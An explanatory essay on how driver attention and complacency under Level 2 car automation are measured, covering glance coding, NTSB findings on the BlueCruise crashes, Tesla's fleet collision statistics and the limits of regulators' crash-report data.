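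The overall count also mixes very different activities. The most common secondary task in the study was interacting with a passenger, which a driver can do while watching the road. The share of epochs with a mainly mental task fell from 39.0 per cent with neither function on to 31.7 per cent with both on. This drop is larger than that in secondary tasks overall, so the lower total is not evidence that drivers handled their phones less.

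### When a look at the instrument panel is supervision

Russell and colleagues counted glances at the instrument panel as off-road. Drivers have to check the automation's status there to supervise it well, so a rule like this can make good supervision look like complacency.

In epochs where the driver was not doing a secondary task, long looks off the road were more common with both functions on. The difference came from eight looks of more than 2 seconds at the instrument cluster, compared with one when neither function was on. These drivers may have been reading the status of the automation. If so, it would be wrong to count the looks as either distracted or attentive, because a long look is risky even when its purpose is sensible.

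The researchers also coded a secondary task called monitoring or adjusting the instrument panel. To record it, coders needed more evidence than a glance, such as seeing the driver press a button or hearing navigation directions. The category also included the display in the centre of the dashboard, because coders often could not tell which function the driver was using. Changing the temperature could therefore receive the same code as changing the cruise control's speed. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that some of this activity is expected of people supervising the automation.

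Counting instrument panel use as a secondary task matters most in the 250-mile Tesla trips, where secondary tasks fell from 73 per cent of epochs with neither function on to 65 per cent with both on. Drivers were monitoring or adjusting the instrument panel in 38 per cent of epochs with neither function on and 29 per cent with both on. If they did no other secondary task in those epochs, excluding instrument panel use leaves about 35 per cent in both conditions.

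The report's summary table gives lower figures for the category, 29 and 20 per cent, but the difference also disappears with those figures. In the main study, the category is at about 10 per cent in both conditions, according to the same table, so removing it there would hardly change the comparison.

Researchers can report off-road glance time both with and without glances at the instrument panel. If automation increases off-road time only when these glances are included, a plausible explanation is that drivers are supervising the system. If the increase remains when they are excluded, drivers are probably looking at something else.

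### What eyes on the road cannot show

A driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else, and the coder will mark her as attentive. If automation makes this more common, the share of time spent looking away will understate complacency, even if coders label every glance correctly.

An on-road label also does not show what the driver was looking at. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers avoiding obstacles looked further ahead more often when the car steered itself, and drove less steadily after taking back control. A coder who only separates on-road from off-road looks would miss this shift in gaze. Looking further ahead could help a driver anticipate traffic, but it could also mean she is no longer checking the car's position in its lane.

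Drivers can notice some things without looking straight at them, but Jansen and colleagues point out that neither coders nor eye trackers record what people see from the corner of the eye. A driver glancing at the instrument panel may still notice brake lights ahead, while one looking down at a phone in her lap is less likely to. Counting both as equally inattentive exaggerates the danger of glancing at the panel.

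*Exploratory Development of Algorithms for Determining Driver Attention Status* describes four programs that Virginia Tech developed from video of 24 drivers to estimate a driver's attentiveness from moment to moment. The best one used the car's speed and the separate glance locations, without merging them into groups. Merging locations may therefore make coding more reliable but discard information about attention. However, the researchers judged the programs against a standard that also came from video of the drivers, so it could not reveal inattention that left no visible sign.

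## Who controls the fleet data

Many cars with partial automation now do some of the coders' work. A camera facing the driver estimates where she is looking, and the car's computers track exactly when the automation is on. Researchers who install their own cameras film a few dozen people, while a carmaker can collect such records from thousands of cars. But the carmaker decides which signals to keep, how long to keep them and who outside the company may see them.

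### What the car records

The Mercedes-Benz test cars in Ebel and colleagues' study logged gaze, touches on the central screen, and whether any passenger had buckled up. They also recorded speed and steering-wheel angle four times a second. Tesla counts emergency braking, hard acceleration, horn use and warnings to inattentive drivers across its North American fleet.

Outsiders have to reconstruct even something as basic as whether the automation is on, for example by using software to read the dashboard icons. That method failed for 20 of the 50 owners in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's analysis. However, research cameras have a major advantage over a log of gaze zones because they show the phone in the driver's hand.

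A carmaker's records can also have large gaps. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes from early 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, when it hit a stationary car on a highway at more than 70 mph. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes what the investigators could recover.

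The module that stores BlueCruise data did not capture the San Antonio crash, and the continuous data stream to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before it. In the Philadelphia crash, the module saved only the last 2 seconds, and the stream covered none of the trip. Investigators needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from the driver-monitoring system's supplier. NTSB says that without that help, neither its staff nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

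A separate module kept 5 seconds of gaze data. The San Antonio driver looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road in between for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. His eyes were off the road for 80 per cent of the time, but no single look away lasted 2 seconds, so a study that counted only long glances would have missed his inattention. The car gave no warning in those 5 seconds either, because it warned drivers only after they had looked away continuously for 5 seconds, and each brief look at the road reset the timer.

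In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds before the crash. She had been drinking, and the NTSB concluded that she was probably also using a phone. When investigators had someone look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel in the same model of car, the system still classified the gaze as "Front Windshield".

Fleet records that relied on Ford's gaze-monitoring system would make drivers look more attentive than they were. The records would also lack a baseline from manual driving, because Ford designed the system to monitor gaze while BlueCruise is engaged. Ford also receives data only from owners who consent to sending it, and they may differ from owners who refuse.

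### Touchscreens in Mercedes-Benz test cars

A carmaker's data let Ebel and colleagues measure glance length with speed control alone as well as with Level 2. The average glance was 12 per cent longer with speed control alone, based on 770 touchscreen sequences, and 20 per cent longer with Level 2.

The sample was large enough for the team to check whether the Level 2 result held at different speeds, which few of the camera studies could have done. On straight roads, Level 2 lengthened the average glance by 17 per cent below 50 km/h, 26 per cent between 50 and 100 km/h, and 17 per cent above that, so the effect was not confined to fast roads. But some combinations of speed, curve and automation had only 30 to 50 sequences.

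The odds that a sequence included a glance of more than 2 seconds were 3.6 times as high with Level 2. Under the published model, the share of sequences with such a glance on a typical trip was about 59 per cent with Level 2, roughly double the 28 per cent in manual driving. Part of that difference could come from longer sequences, which give a driver more chances to take one long glance. The 20 per cent increase in average glance length doesn't have this problem. Ebel and colleagues describe the change in odds as a 263 per cent increase and compare it with the 425 per cent increase in long glances that MIT researchers found around Autopilot disengagements. But the MIT figure is a change in the share of glances, not in the odds per sequence.

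The paper also concludes that drivers use the touchscreen more when automation is on, but its design does not establish this. The models include only sequences in which the driver was already using the screen, and they estimate how likely the driver was to touch a particular element. The odds of touching a map were 2.3 times as high with Level 2, while the odds of pressing an ordinary button did not change. A driver who used the screen only once an hour with Level 2 on, but always for the map, would raise the map figure. To measure how often drivers start using the screen, the team would have had to divide the number of sequences by the hours or miles driven in each mode.

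Privacy rules prevented the team from telling drivers apart, so the models treat trips by the same employee as trips by different people. If a few people made many of the Level 2 trips, the result is less certain than it appears. If those people also habitually take long glances, the study overstates the effect of automation. The team cannot check either possibility by leaving out one driver at a time, as researchers can in a camera study.

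The drivers were employees with special licences for prototypes, and Ebel and colleagues consider them expert users. Experts may divide their attention better than ordinary owners or may trust the automation more, so the direction of this bias is unclear. The lack of video has a more predictable effect, because a driver who puts her phone on her lap and ignores the touchscreen does not appear in the data.

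### Miles per collision

The fleet figures the public sees most often are about crashes. Tesla publishes the average distance between major collisions for cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the current version of its Level 2 system for highways and city streets. Electrek gives the 2026 figure as 5.3 million miles, compared with 660,000 for the average US driver. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports the figures for manually driven Teslas.

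| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 855,000 |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 |

Teslas using the automation go about eight times as far between collisions as the US average. But manually driven Teslas with active safety features, which include automatic emergency braking and forward collision warnings, already go 3.3 times as far as the average. Teslas using the automation go only 2.4 times as far as these manually driven Teslas.

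Tesla calculates the US average by dividing all the miles that Americans drive by the number of vehicles involved in crashes after which at least one passenger car needed towing. Its own count consists mainly of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint. A car that drives away from a crash in which the other car needs towing adds to the national count, but usually wouldn't be counted if it were a Tesla, which makes the average driver look worse. Crashes that nobody reports to the police have the opposite effect, although they are probably rarer among crashes that require towing.

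In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman calls Tesla's report marketing rather than serious safety analysis. He notes that the average American car is more than 12 years old. A new car with automatic emergency braking should crash less than an old one without it, whatever the driver is doing.

Road type matters too, because highways have fewer crashes per mile than streets and drivers use automation more on highways. The usual correction gives both groups the same mix of roads:

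adjusted rate = sum over road types of (crash rate on that type × its share of miles in the shared mix)

Noah Goodall, a civil engineer, corrected Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*. Tesla's figures implied that cars on Autopilot crashed 43 per cent less often than cars with active safety features alone, but the difference fell to 10 per cent after he allowed for highway driving. He also estimated that adjusting for drivers' ages would raise the reported crash rates by 11 per cent, since Tesla owners were less likely than other drivers to be in the age groups that crash most.

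Tesla later revised its past reports, merging the two groups of manually driven cars. In *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023), Goodall notes that the merged figures look as if most of those cars had no active safety features, although most drivers are known to leave such features on. He lists possible explanations but could not test them without Tesla's data.

Tesla has since published miles and events by road type in *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European approval of the system. In North America in 2025, highways accounted for 63 per cent of miles with the automation on and 46 per cent of manual miles in cars with active safety features. Anyone can use the tables to correct the rate of automatic emergency braking for road type. Cars using the automation had 81 per cent fewer of these braking events per mile than manually driven cars before the correction,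 and 78 per cent fewer after it. Goodall's objection about highways was strong for the early Autopilot figures, but road mix explains little of this newer difference.

Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. The automated group also includes only cars with Tesla's newer computer hardware, while the manual group apparently includes older cars. Both differences would tend to make the automation look safer, as long as drivers prefer to use it in easier conditions. Goodall told reporters that the updated figures looked fairly good on the surface but that he had little faith in them because of Tesla's past conduct, according to The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*.

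### What a collision rate says about attention

Even a perfectly adjusted collision rate would not measure complacency, because the rate also depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose an early version fails 100 times in a million miles and drivers miss 5 per cent of the failures, which leads to 5 collisions. A better version fails 10 times over the same distance, but drivers who have stopped watching miss 25 per cent of the failures. That leads to 2.5 collisions, half as many as before, even though drivers are five times as likely to miss a failure.

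A low collision rate limits how much harm complacency can be doing. If cars have one major collision every 5.3 million automated miles, lapses of supervision cannot end in major collisions more often than that on those roads. To learn how attentive drivers are, outsiders would also need to know how often drivers took over to correct the car and how many of those takeovers were necessary. Takeovers appear in a carmaker's log, but judging whether they were necessary usually requires video.

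Tesla uses its warnings to drivers as more direct evidence of attention. Of 513 million lane changes made with the automation on in North America, 2.5 per cent came within 7 seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. The dashboard describes this as high attentiveness. But a warning shows only that the driver crossed the system's threshold, and drivers can look away a good deal without crossing it. The San Antonio driver, who was using Ford's system, received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before he hit the stationary car. A 7-second window would have missed both, although he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Any count of warnings has this weakness, including Tesla's.

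Drivers also learn what triggers an alert from the driver-monitoring camera. In *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology*, a press release from the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics (2026), Pnina Gershon describes "check behaviors", in which drivers look at the road just long enough to prevent an alert. If these become more common with practice, warnings will decline without any improvement in attention, and complacency will appear to fade in the fleet data when it has not.

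Two other Tesla findings need similar care. In more than 90 per cent of lane changes by its engineering cars in Europe, the driver checked a mirror, window or screen first, which Tesla takes as confirmation that the automation does not induce complacency. But these drivers were trained Tesla operators whose job was to supervise the car. Tesla also reports 67 per cent fewer fatigue events on highways with the automation on. The cars use the cabin camera to detect "fatigued driving patterns". If those patterns include weaving, a drowsy driver will be harder to detect when the car is steering. The dashboard's summary does not give enough detail to confirm or rule out this bias.

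### Crash reports to the regulator

In the United States, the main official source is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company must report a crash if Level 2 automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It must file the report within five days of learning of the crash.

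Until June 2025, companies also had to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed but none of these things happened. They now have to report such tow-away crashes only for cars that drive themselves without supervision, so a fall in Level 2 reports after that date could come from the rule change.

NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the data. The agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. In 2026, some commenters on the order asked for a database better suited to research. NHTSA replied that research was not the primary goal, but that it would consider ways to present the data more helpfully. It publishes the reports monthly, without personal details or information that companies successfully claim is confidential business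 information. In earlier reports, companies sometimes recorded Level 2 systems as fully automated ones and vice versa, and NHTSA is still correcting these errors.

The counts also depend on whether a company finds out about its crashes. Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 per cent of the total, and learned of most of those crashes from data the cars sent. Ford, whose cars did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off, filed 35. It learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when investigators called. NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes. Comparing brands by these counts would penalize the company that detects its crashes best.

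Tesla's own crash detection also has gaps. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that a car can report a crash only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. Tesla mostly received data on crashes that fired an airbag or another explosive restraint, and an airbag deploys in only about 18 per cent of police-reported crashes. These gaps affect any comparison of Tesla's count with police records, but they do not distort Tesla's comparison of its own cars if they are the same with automation on and off.

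NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 automation to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes. It also wants the cars' crash recorders to store when the automation was available and engaged, what alerts the driver received, and which systems had faults. If NHTSA agrees, investigators will have a much better record of individual crashes. Researchers would still not know how many miles were driven with automation on. NTSB asked for that mileage data in 2017, but it closed the recommendation in 2026 after NHTSA failed to carry it out in full.

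Other recent US decisions have done little to improve data access. In December 2024, NHTSA extended crash recordings from 5 to 20 seconds but added nothing about automation, and in 2025 it dropped a plan to consider adding it. In 2026 it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme that included transparency measures. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes AV STEP as a programme for automated driving systems, so it would not have opened Level 2 data.

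Europe requires more from the recorders. According to the NTSB, all new passenger cars in the European Union have had to store the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems before a crash since July 2024, which in effect covers Level 2. These records help explain crashes but don't cover the thousands of hours in which drivers look away and nothing happens. The approval of Tesla's system has also made some aggregate data public. EVwire describes figures from about 70,000 users in five European countries between April and August 2026, and according to the blog Live in the Future, Tesla must report safety data to the Dutch vehicle authority every year. Outsiders can use published totals to redo a correction for road type, but not to follow individual drivers over their first year.

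### Interests and access

Companies have commercial reasons to keep fleet data to themselves. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) reports interviews with employees of companies developing self-driving cars, who saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. This reasoning probably also applies to Level 2, where many of the same signals help a company improve its product.

Tesla prepared its dashboard to obtain exemptions from European rules. One exemption would let the car start manoeuvres such as lane changes even just after warning the driver about inattention. Evidence that drivers are attentive supports that request, so Tesla has a clear interest in the result, though that does not make the numbers false. Tesla's own description of its method shows the mismatch between its count and the US average, but it is only a possibility that the company released its findings selectively.

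Insurers, who fund IIHS, also have an interest in the results. They pay for crashes and gain from rules that prevent them, even if those rules make cars less pleasant to drive. An IIHS study that NTSB cites found that Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 automation did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The study compared cars with and without the automation, regardless of whether drivers were using it. If drivers had it on for 10 per cent of their miles and it halved their crash rate there, the overall rate would fall by only 5 per cent, which is easy to miss. Data on when the automation was on would allow a more precise estimate, but the carmakers hold those data.

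Consortia depend on their members. Gershon co-directs MIT's Advanced Vehicle Technology Consortium, whose members include carmakers, suppliers and insurers. The MIT press release presents the BlueCruise crashes as an opportunity for better technology, while NTSB saw an urgent need for performance requirements. The difference in emphasis may reflect the consortium's membership, or simply that its researchers design such technology. Another group, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, pools data from NHTSA and nine carmakers. Its study of how widespread these systems are did not include Tesla, which accounts for most Level 2 crash reports.

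Interested parties do publish inconvenient results. Ebel and colleagues, one of whom worked for a Mercedes-Benz software company, reported that automation lengthened drivers' glances in Mercedes-Benz cars. The researchers who ran the insurer-funded Volvo trials published all 91 comparisons, including those that favoured the automation. These examples are evidence against the idea that funding dictates findings, but they cannot show how many analyses went unpublished.

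Funding may have more influence on which questions researchers ask. Researchers could use the Mercedes-Benz data to study touchscreen use but not phone use. Ebel and colleagues suggest that limits on how demanding in-car screens may be should vary with the level of automation. If that led to looser limits during automated driving, it would suit a company that sells large touchscreens. The suggestion also assumes that drivers kept their driving equally safe in every mode, which is what studies of complacency are meant to test.

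An access agreement could narrow the questions further by specifying which signals a researcher may use or by letting the company review the paper. None of the studies described here shows a company using such a right to suppress a result. If results were published selectively, the direction of the error would depend on who chose them. Suppose a carmaker has measured five versions of its software, which increased the share of time drivers spent looking away by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 percentage points. If it releases only the two lowest results, the published average will be 2 points instead of 5. A critic who had the same data and published only the two highest would report an average of 8. A company could rule out this kind of selection by announcing, before it collects the data, which measures it will publish, and then publishing them for every version.
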